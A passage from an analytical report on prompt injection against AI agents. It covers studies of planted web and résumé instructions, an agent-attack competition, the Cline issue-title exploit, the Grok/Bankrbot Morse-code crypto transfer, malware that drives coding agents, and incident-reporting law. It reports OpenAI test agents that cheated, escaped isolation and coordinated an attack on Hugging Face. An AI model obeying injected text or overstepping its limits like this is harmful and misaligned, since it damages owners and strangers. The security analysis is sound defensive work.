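Of these groups, only Khodayari and colleagues reported systematic tests of the instructions they found. They took 100 different instructions and asked 13 language models to summarize the page containing each one. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

The page's format strongly affected how often models obeyed the hidden instructions. When models received a page as plain text, they obeyed in 3.9% of runs, and small models in 8%. With the page's original code, the rate was 1.1%, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden from human readers. Including the server's full response reduced the rate to 0.2%. But models failed to produce a usable answer in about a quarter of those runs, often because the input was too long, so the low rate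 is not entirely due to models resisting the instructions.

Commercial models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs. In six runs across the whole test, a model identified the hostile instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German. These failures only changed a summary. The models had no tools, so the tests cannot show how often an agent would obey an instruction to delete files or send money.

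In December 2025, Unit 42 reported the clearest example of a criminal purpose, a page selling military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Its creator clearly wanted to get a scam past a real kind of safeguard and put much more effort into it than a prankster would. Unit 42 titles its account "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass" but acknowledges that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer, so the case is an observed attempt.

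### Hidden text in résumés

Job applications provide better evidence that planted text reaches the software it targets. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, and the rest from employers' application systems over six and a half years.

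Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of detector and found hidden injections in about 1% of résumés, or roughly 2,000. One detector checks for signs of hidden text, such as tiny letters or white text on a white background, then uses a language model to assess whether the hiding was deliberate. The other compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it.

More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instructions. Applicants had usually hidden lists of skills or made-up experience, which could also influence simple keyword-matching software. If prompt injection means text that gives an AI instructions, the rate falls from about one résumé in 100 to fewer than one in 1,000. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a news release about the study, does not make this distinction and reports that at least 1% of résumés contained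 "hidden instructions".

The release also describes the trend as accelerating quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of résumés with injections spiked in 2024 and then fell slightly in the most recent year. The number of résumés with injections still grew, because people submitted more résumés overall. The share is a better guide to how often applicants cheat, but an employer estimating how many manipulated applications to expect needs the number.

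Greenhouse, another hiring platform, told The Independent that 1% of applications contain "resume hacks", including AI prompts. This looks consistent with the hireEZ study's estimate, but Greenhouse's "hacks" may cover different tricks.

Hidden promotion can work, at least in tests. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text to résumés without adding new qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. When candidates differed more in quality, it helped less on average but occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

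The victim in such a case would be the applicant who lost an interview, and they would probably never find out. A lack of known victims is therefore less reassuring here than it would be if money were stolen, since the owner would be likely to notice. The hireEZ study also measures only how often applicants hide text, not whether they gain from it. A program that only ranks résumés is a borderline agent, because someone else decides what to do with the ranking.

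### What skilled attackers achieve in tests

A public competition gives a better idea of what determined people can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 simulated situations, such as sorting email or fixing software.

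Participants wrote text for an email, file or web page that the agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even a success rate of 0.5% offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 139 attempts for a better-than-even chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attempts do not fit these assumptions, because people learn from failures and some situations are harder than others.

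Unlike a typical attacker, participants could see the earlier conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent respond before revising their text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice.

Other features of the competition could have lowered the rate. An attack that triggered the harmful action but left a clue for the user usually counted as a failure. The organizers also judged only the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit. Of these, 12.8% succeeded, four times the headline rate, although participants probably submitted their most promising attempts.

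### Why the success rate cannot be multiplied by the number of pages

Multiplying the 15,387 planted instructions by the competition's 3.2% success rate gives about 490, but this is not a meaningful estimate of successful attacks. The 3.2% rate is per attempt on an agent, and an instruction on a web page leads to an attempt only when an agent reads it. A single page could produce anywhere from zero to thousands of attempts, depending on how often agents visit it.

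The instructions on the web also differ from those in the competition, where competitors wrote for a particular agent with particular tools and improved their text after each failure. Most web instructions are short, fixed phrases, and the people who post them cannot see the result. Many ask for things that would not count as harm in the competition, such as random numbers or a story about a unicorn.

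A useful estimate would require knowing how many times agents read the text, how many of those agents could carry out the request, how often they obey, and how often the action hurts someone. If 100 agents read each of the 13 instructions that seek confidential data, a tenth of those agents have access to the data, and 1% of those with access obey, the expected number of thefts is 1.3. With 10,000 readers per instruction, it is 130.

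These inputs are invented, but they show that the estimate depends mainly on how many agents read the pages. None of the web searches measured that number, so the estimate could be far too high or far too low.

### What each study establishes

| Study | Did someone plant text? | Did an agent read it? | Did the agent obey? | Was anyone harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, but no total | Not measured | Not measured | No victim identified |
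| Unit 42 | Yes, but no total | Not established | No confirmed success against an ad reviewer | No victim identified |
| Sewani | Yes, ten examples | Not established | Claimed, without a documented case | No victim identified |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Yes, 15,387 instructions | Only in tests | In 1.6% of test runs | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, in about 1% of résumés, mostly without instructions | Probably, since many came from a matching product | Not measured | Not measured |
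| Dziemian and colleagues | Only in simulations | Yes, in simulations | In 3.2% of attempts | No, the harm was simulated |

Several accounts of this research make much stronger claims than the table supports. AI News (2026) reported Google's findings with the claim that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had examined stored copies of web pages and did not report any hijacked agents. Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that attackers were executing injections against "production AI systems", and mentioned web pages, documents and emails. His sources were the Google and Forcepoint searches, which covered only web pages.

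Other outlets were more careful. SecurityWeek described Google's project as a search for injection attempts and listed the harmless categories alongside the malicious ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the planted text to traps waiting for an agent. That comparison fits the evidence better, because text can be planted without any agent having acted on it.

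Some of the exaggeration began with the companies. Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he documents no such action. In a later article, Forcepoint calls the ten examples "working attacks". By contrast, OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a threat-feed entry on the same ten examples, notes that nobody had reported confirmed exploitation.

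The searches show that people have put instructions for AI on live websites, and that a few of these people want money or data. Prompt injection is therefore no longer confined to laboratories, and "in the wild" accurately describes where the text is. The searches do not establish that the text has worked on anyone's agent. Separate evidence shows that attackers have succeeded against agents in other cases with identified victims.

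### Who publishes the searches, and what they miss

Most of these researchers work for companies with an interest in the results. Palo Alto Networks lists its products in Unit 42's article, and Forcepoint ends its article by explaining how it protects customers. HireEZ supplied the résumés and one of the study's authors, and has built the detectors into its software. Google sells AI assistants and security services, so it has reasons to reassure customers as well as to warn them. The academic study of web pages has no obvious product to promote, and it concludes more moderately that injection is widespread enough to deserve attention but "not yet a dominant threat".

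Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched at least partly for familiar phrases, so their searches are most likely to find crude instructions. This may partly explain why Google saw so little sophistication. The email in the EchoLeak attack looked like normal business text, so a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would probably have missed it. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their method can also miss text in other languages, instructions inside images, and sites that show hostile text only to AI visitors, and they regard their count as a minimum.

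Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it excludes the private emails and documents that many office agents read. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes such sources as a way to attack Gemini in Google's office software, sometimes without any user input. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney demonstrated the risk for Forcepoint by hiding an instruction in an email. The laboratory test used a summarizer with no defenses.

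The web results cannot show how common injection is in private messages. An attacker who wants one company's files can email an employee directly, and so has little reason to leave instructions on a public page and wait for the right agent to visit. Email and document providers could measure this by searching for messages that contain hostile instructions and counting how many an assistant read.

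## Attacks on agents with known victims

In at least two cases from 2026, an outsider used injected text to make an agent act against people who had not consented, and the consequences are well documented. In one, the title of a bug report to the makers of Cline, an AI coding tool, led to an unauthorized release of the software. In the other, a Morse code message to xAI's chatbot Grok led to a theft of cryptocurrency. Attackers have also put malicious code into software that developers trust, and one such attack did far more damage than either case.

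### How a flaw in Cline's issue agent led to an unauthorized release

Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, where users report bugs by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025, the developers added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and sort these issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of what followed, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and that Claude could run commands while analyzing it.

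The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that the title of each issue went straight into Claude's instructions. In *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), he reports that a title telling Claude to install a helper program worked every time he tried it on his own copy of the project. He demonstrated only this first step, but reasoned that an attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline's nightly release process reuses and steal the credentials for publishing the software. He had grounds for this because he had already used the same technique in other disclosures.

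Michael Bargury of Zenity later pieced together the attack from public archives of GitHub activity. His article, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), together with the accounts by Khan and Cline, gives this order of events:

- **1 January 2026:** Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried to reach Cline three more times by 7 February and got no useful reply.
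- **28 January:** Someone using the account name "glthub-actions", which imitates an official GitHub name, opened an issue with a hostile title on Cline's real project. The same person closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".
- **31 January to 3 February:** Cline's nightly release process failed in ways that Khan recognized as typical of an open-source attack tool he had written himself.
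- **9 February:** Khan published his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable agent and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages.
- **10 February:** Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for Cline. He passed the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked them all.
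- **17 February:** Someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The new version also installed the agent software OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The attack on Cline's agent therefore began 12 days before Khan published anything. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports instead that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. The release did come eight days after the article, on 17 February, but the vulnerable agent no longer existed by then, so the attacker must have used a token stolen earlier.

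The order matters because people argue about whether publishing a flaw helps attackers. Snyk's account suggests that the attacker learned the method from Khan's article. Bargury's evidence suggests that the attacker already had it from Khan's tests, which he had run in a public copy of Cline's project. Anyone could see his test issues there from 2 January, and the hostile title of 28 January closely followed their wording. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently. The demonstration did lead to a real attack, but apparently through Khan's test material rather than his article.

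Publication also led Cline to fix the flaw within half an hour, after 39 days of private reports had no effect. But it may have affected when the release happened. The anonymous email arrived a day after the article, and a thief who knew that Cline was replacing its credentials had a reason to use the stolen ones soon.

Part of this account is inference. Bargury is highly confident that the person who opened the issue also published the package, while Khan only presumes it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen the token through the issue agent but does not confirm that this attacker did.

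The attacker's motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws to earn rewards. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account had targeted a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The release also installed a legitimate program when it could have installed malware. But the attacker imitated an official account name and disguised the issue afterwards, which a researcher acting openly would have had little reason to do. Whatever the motive, the case qualifies as confirmed exploitation with realized harm, because somebody stole a credential and ran unwanted software on strangers' computers, and neither Cline nor its users had agreed to a test.

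Cline's reassurance on 11 February was an honest mistake. Its staff had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one. In the same message, Cline reported that an audit of its past releases had found nothing unauthorized. The audit was correct, but it could not rule out future misuse of the exposed token.

### One event or two, and how many victims

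The AI Incident Database combines the flaw, the theft and the release in one entry, *Incident 1680*, following its practice of adding later developments to an existing incident. The entry is dated 17 February, has five reports, and lists Cline, users of its command-line tool and software developers as allegedly harmed.

The attack also seems to meet Kumar and colleagues' two conditions for a separate record, because Cline's advisory is a new source and the unwanted installations raise a new question of harm. But the Registry appears to list the case as a responsible disclosure.

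Khan's report was a demonstration with no victim, and the theft and release were an attack with several. A count of attacks would treat these as two events, although both involved the same flaw. Totals can be wrong when a list combines entries from different kinds of source. The unauthorized package also has its own record in a database of malicious software, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), so a careless total could count the one flaw three times, as a disclosure, an incident and a malicious package.

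The number of victims is harder to establish. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes these as installations on "roughly 4,000 developer systems". But one computer can download a package several times, and automated systems that build and test software download packages too.

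The 4,000 downloads are about what Cline normally gets in eight hours, including the usual share of automated traffic. The security company Socket, in an article attached to the AIID entry, reports that Cline usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Microsoft's security team provides independent evidence that some installations were real. It saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, but The Hacker News gives no number for the increase.

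The harm to each user was small. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the package did not start OpenClaw's background service. Rizwan states that nobody accessed or stole user data. That claim is better supported than most of its kind, because Cline compared the package with the previous version file by file and found only the added installation command and a new version number.

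OSV nevertheless records that the package "was found to contain malicious code", while Rizwan writes that Cline delivered no malicious code. The two accounts agree on what the code did but differ on whether installing a harmless program without permission is malicious.

Cline is the clearest victim, since someone stole its credential and published software under its name. Users who received OpenClaw without asking for it are also victims under Kumar and colleagues' low threshold. Nobody has established how many there were, and 4,000 is better treated as a rough upper limit than a count. Khan originally warned that malware could reach millions of developers through Cline's editor extensions. That did not happen, partly because Cline did replace the credentials for those extensions on 9 February.

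### The cryptocurrency transfer through Grok

In early May 2026, a user of the social network X got two AI agents to send them about three billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB. The agents were Grok, which answers public posts on X, and Bankrbot, a trading bot from the company Bankr that moves cryptocurrency when instructed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot. The translation was an order to transfer the tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out.

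Grok did much of what the user openly asked. Its translation became dangerous because Bankrbot treated a public post from Grok's account as an order to spend money. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that it automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. The person or program controlling the account can then use the wallet.

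Permissions may also have played a part. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that a Bankr membership token in Grok's wallet had expanded the wallet's ability to make transfers. According to the AIID, the attacker reportedly sent the token to the wallet, while CryptoSlate writes that the attacker identified it there before the attack. Bankr later turned off actions triggered by replies on X, which suggests that it saw accepting such orders as part of the problem.

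The transfer itself is well established, because it took place on a public blockchain and Bankr acknowledged that a prompt injection had caused it. The size of the loss is less clear:

- **Value at the time:** BeInCrypto puts it at about $174,000 and the AIID at about $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives two ranges on the same page, $150,000–$200,000 and $155,000–$180,000.
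- **Amount returned:** Bankr said about 80% of the funds came back, according to TodayOnChain. A group representing the token's community, the DRB Task Force, disputed Bankr's account and claimed that the attacker offered to return money only after people had obtained his or her personal details.
- **Remaining loss:** If Bankr's 80% is right and applies to the $174,000, about $35,000 was still missing.

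It is also unclear who the victim was. The wallet belonged to a chatbot's account, and Bankr had created it automatically. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr says that neither it nor xAI's staff controlled the wallet. Someone plainly lost control of valuable tokens, but it is hard to say who ended up poorer. The OECD monitor labels the event as realized harm to property. This label fits the OECD's definition, unlike the monitor's incident labels for researchers' findings about Copilot.

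Wang and colleagues rebuilt the transfer as a simulation. None of the five current models they tested repeated it, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, did. Better models may therefore be less likely to relay such an order, though the simulation cannot reproduce every detail of how Grok and Bankrbot were connected. They also rebuilt a $441,000 wallet transfer, which appears to be the one they list among the harms with no attacker, so an agent's own mistake can lose more money than a theft.

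### Malicious software that gives instructions to agents

Attackers can also reach an agent through the software around it. In July 2025, someone added malicious instructions to the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the instructions were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon Web Services' bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token with overly broad permissions let the attacker change the source code. Amazon's release process then automatically included the change in version 1.84.0.

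The attack reached customers' computers but failed there. The code ran when the editor started, but a syntax error kept it from calling the assistant, according to INCIBE's copy of the vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had not changed any customer's systems. Inspecting the code provides stronger evidence than finding nothing in the logs, because the error explains why the code could not have worked on anyone's computer.

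Amazon was still a victim, since an outsider changed its product without permission. For its customers, the case counts as an observed attempt. AWS's first bulletin, copied in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), described an "attempted" code modification and did not mention that Amazon had distributed the modified code. AWS corrected this within two days.

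A real attacker got destructive instructions into a released version of Amazon Q, but the flaw has a base severity score of 4.0 out of 10 on one version of the scale and 5.1 on a newer one. EchoLeak has no known attacker but scores 9.3. The scores are consistent with the vulnerability records, which describe the Amazon Q flaw as code that could not work and EchoLeak as a working attack.

A month later, malicious software succeeded on a large scale. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software that has about six million installations a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the maintainers' account. The altered packages were online for four hours. They searched users' computers for passwords and keys and posted what they found in public GitHub projects. They also tried to use AI coding tools on those computers, including Claude and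 Gemini, in the search.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by a cloud security company that collected data on more than a thousand of the victims, documents the losses:

- More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and over 2,000 of the secrets were unique and verified.
- Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private projects public. These came from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organizations.
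- In a later attack, two compromised accounts published over 500 projects belonging to one organization.

AI agents contributed little to the data theft in the Nx attack. The AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. About half the victims had one of the AI tools installed, and many of those tools were not set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Default limits on which folders Gemini could open stopped nearly a quarter of its searches. Other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

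That step produced more than 20,000 files in Wiz's sample but fewer than 100 valid secrets. If the sample is representative, as Wiz believes, the step found fewer than about 170 valid secrets across all 1,700 users, less than a tenth of the verified secrets. Ordinary code in the malware took the GitHub tokens that led to the exposure of thousands of private projects. It is reasonable to call Nx an AI agent incident but not to count its whole loss as damage done by agents, because most of the harm would have happened without AI under the causation test in the AIID's guide.

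Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* puts the Amazon Q and Nx attacks in the same category, malware that carries instructions for a language model and acts on the result. In both, the attacker could run code on the user's computer before any agent became involved. The agent offered a more flexible way to search or delete files.

The original break-in at Nx resembles the one at Cline. Each began when someone submitted hostile text as a title on GitHub and ended with a stolen npm token. An ordinary script at Nx ran part of the title as commands, while Claude at Cline followed instructions written in English. Nx suffered the larger loss, though its break-in did not require manipulating a language model.

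The malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, also belong with harmful components.

### Agents as weapons and agents that break out of tests

News reports often group these cases with attacks in which a criminal runs the agent. An attacker who rents access to Claude to plan a break-in has not exploited a flaw in someone else's agent. Anthropic's November 2025 report on a group it named GTG-1002 describes attackers who used Claude this way.

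Such cases can dominate a count because AI companies can see what their own users do. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, covering March 2025 to March 2026. That is more than the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, even though Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to identify the users' methods. However, the number of accounts may differ from the number of incidents, because one person may have several accounts, one account may be behind attacks on many victims, and some users may have been stopped before they harmed anyone.

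The remedies differ too. An AI company can reduce misuse by banning accounts and training its models to refuse. These measures do little to protect a business when an agent it uses for legitimate work reads a hostile email. The business needs to limit what the agent can do.

The Nx malware falls between the two kinds of case. The attackers used agents as tools, but the agents belonged to the victims and ran with the victims' access. This is "exploiting agents" only in a loose sense, because Wiz and the Nx maintainers describe no flaw in Claude or Gemini that the attackers needed to exploit. The malware started the programs with their safety prompts switched off.

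In some of the most serious events, nobody directed the agents to attack anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity tests that it had meant to isolate from the outside world. Wang and colleagues summarize an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It found that agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat, discovered agents in other test environments and began coordinating on a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

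Hugging Face reported that the agents reached internal datasets and service credentials and moved through several of its computer clusters over a weekend. The company was a real victim that had not agreed to take part. But no outsider had exploited OpenAI's agents, so the event is a failure with no attacker, even though it looked like an attack to Hugging Face. The count also depends on the unit used, since 700 agents took part in one intrusion with one main victim.

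Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would start coordinating without an attacker's help. They gave 70 agents a decryption task and withheld the key from half. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted. The experiment covers only the beginning of the incident, since no agent obtained a key and the simulation could not reproduce the escape from OpenAI's systems.

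Also in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests. These breaches belong in the same category. Such tests can cause real harm without showing that criminals are successfully attacking agents. They should therefore count toward estimates of how often agents cause damage, but not toward estimates of how often attackers hijack agents.

### What the confirmed cases have in common

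The table lists the five cases in which an attacker targeted an agent or the software around it. The last column refers to the people who used the affected product or owned the affected wallet.

| Case | Agent's role | Documented result | Main source | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Hidden code was meant to give it destructive instructions | No changes to customers' systems | AWS | Observed attempt |
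| Nx, August 2025 | Malware asked victims' agents to find files | Over 2,000 secrets and 6,700 private projects exposed, mostly without the agents' help | Wiz | Realized harm |
| ClawHub, early 2026 | Users could add malicious skills to their agents | 341 malicious skills, number of victims not established | Koi | Observed attempt |
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Probably obeyed a hostile issue title | Stolen token and unwanted software on an unknown number of computers | Rizwan | Realized harm |
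| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Grok relayed a hidden order and Bankrbot executed it | About $174,000 in tokens, much of it reportedly returned | BeInCrypto | Realized harm |

Injected text led an agent to cause harm in only two of the five cases, Cline and Grok. Wang and colleagues also found two harmful prompt injections among their 72 field incidents, though these may not be the same two. At Cline, the injected text affected only the company's own systems. Users received an altered package, as in the Nx and Amazon Q cases. Filters for hostile instructions might have protected Cline, but they would not have helped a developer who installed version 2.3.0.

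Excessive permissions are a more consistent feature of these attacks. Cline's issue agent could run commands for any stranger, although its job was to sort bug reports. Nx's automation had permission to change the whole project, Amazon's token granted too much access, and Bankrbot treated public replies as orders to move money. Narrower permissions could have stopped each attack or limited the damage, even if the hostile text or code had got through.

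These cases also left traces that outsiders could examine. Bargury recovered the deleted Cline issue from a public archive, researchers could download the altered packages, and anyone could follow Grok's tokens on the blockchain. None of the five cases involves the theft of company files through an assistant such as Copilot. A list built on public traces could easily miss that kind of theft.

Victims can miss an attack even when the evidence is public. The Nx malware posted stolen secrets on GitHub, where anyone could find them. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations affected by the attack, and the vast majority replied that this was the first they had heard of it.

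## What the law requires to be reported

Reporting laws are meant to make companies tell an authority, and sometimes the people affected, about attacks such as the one on Nx. By December 2026 several of these laws could apply to AI agents, but none in force requires a company to report a flaw merely because a researcher has shown that it can be exploited. None of them would therefore have required EchoLeak to be reported to a regulator.

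| Law | Trigger | Who reports to whom | First deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | System provider to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Model provider to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
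| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Manufacturer to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Organization responsible for the data to a data protection authority | 72 hours | In force |
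| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Developer of a frontier model to a state office | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident | Critical infrastructure company to CISA | 72 hours | Awaiting a final rule |

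### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes, but the harm must still occur, so a proof of concept with no victim does not qualify.

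Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems. According to Jones Walker (2025), a US law firm, these providers have between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its type and severity. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because of its purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the relevant areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Software that screens job applicants falls into one of these areas, but an assistant that searches a user's email normally does not. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat connected agents as a single system if their joint purpose is high-risk, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

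In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty in Article 73. But the postponed provisions include the test for whether a system is high-risk, so on a plain reading the duty doesn't cover any systems until those provisions apply. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, except that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

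The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. A company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. A company that builds on another firm's model will usually report to a national authority. Reports about two similar hiring agents could therefore go to different regulators, although the AI Office must pass the reports it receives on to the provider's national authority.

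Article 20, which has been postponed to December 2027, comes closer to requiring reports of hazards. Once it applies, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities. A researcher's attack on a hiring agent could trigger that duty before anyone loses a job offer, but the same attack on an office assistant would not, because the assistant is not a high-risk system.

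### General-purpose models and the Hugging Face report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them and possible remedies without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it: 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

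This duty falls on the maker of the model, which may not be the company that runs the assistant. In that case, if an attacker steals data through the assistant, the company that runs it has the logs, and the model's maker may never learn of the theft.

OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but legal commentators disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a company that sells AI Act training, Hennis (2026) thinks the Act may not have required a report.

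The text of the Act can be read to support both positions. The agents reached internal datasets and service credentials, but it is debatable whether that amounts to "serious harm to property" or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. They were also running in an internal test, and the definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system, whereas Article 55 refers to models. If companies report doubtful cases as a precaution, the number of reports will partly reflect how cautious they are.

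### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without AI. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and also apply to products that were already on the market. Manufacturers must report two kinds of event through a single online platform, described in the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

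The first kind is an actively exploited vulnerability. According to ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?*, this requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the system owner's permission. CISA's definition of active exploitation is similar but also includes failed attempts. Under the Act's introductory text, flaws that researchers and others find through good-faith testing, with no malicious intent, should not be subject to mandatory notification.

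The second kind is a severe incident affecting the product's security. An incident can be severe without causing damage if it is "capable of" undermining the product's protection of important data, or of getting malicious code into the product or its users' systems. The altered Amazon Q extension would probably have met this test if the rules had applied in July 2025, because it carried an attacker's instructions to customers' computers.

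The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the reporting deadlines for manufacturers. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident.

Whether the Act covers a cloud assistant depends on how the vendor supplies it. The law applies to a "product with digital elements", including remote data processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs for one of its functions. The servers behind an assistant in an installed office program or phone app would probably count. An assistant that people use only through a website probably would not, although another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, imposes separate reporting duties on many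 cloud services. Coding tools such as Cline's command-line program are easier to classify because users install them.

Copilot is available both in installed programs and on the web, so the same flaw could affect a covered product and an uncovered service. A vendor that wanted to report as little as possible could argue that an attack happened only in the web version. That argument is weaker under the definition if both versions rely on the same servers.

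### When a researcher's access is a data breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. The definition has no intent requirement, so a researcher who uses a flaw in an assistant to read a stranger's email has caused a breach, even if they stop at the first message and report the flaw the same day.

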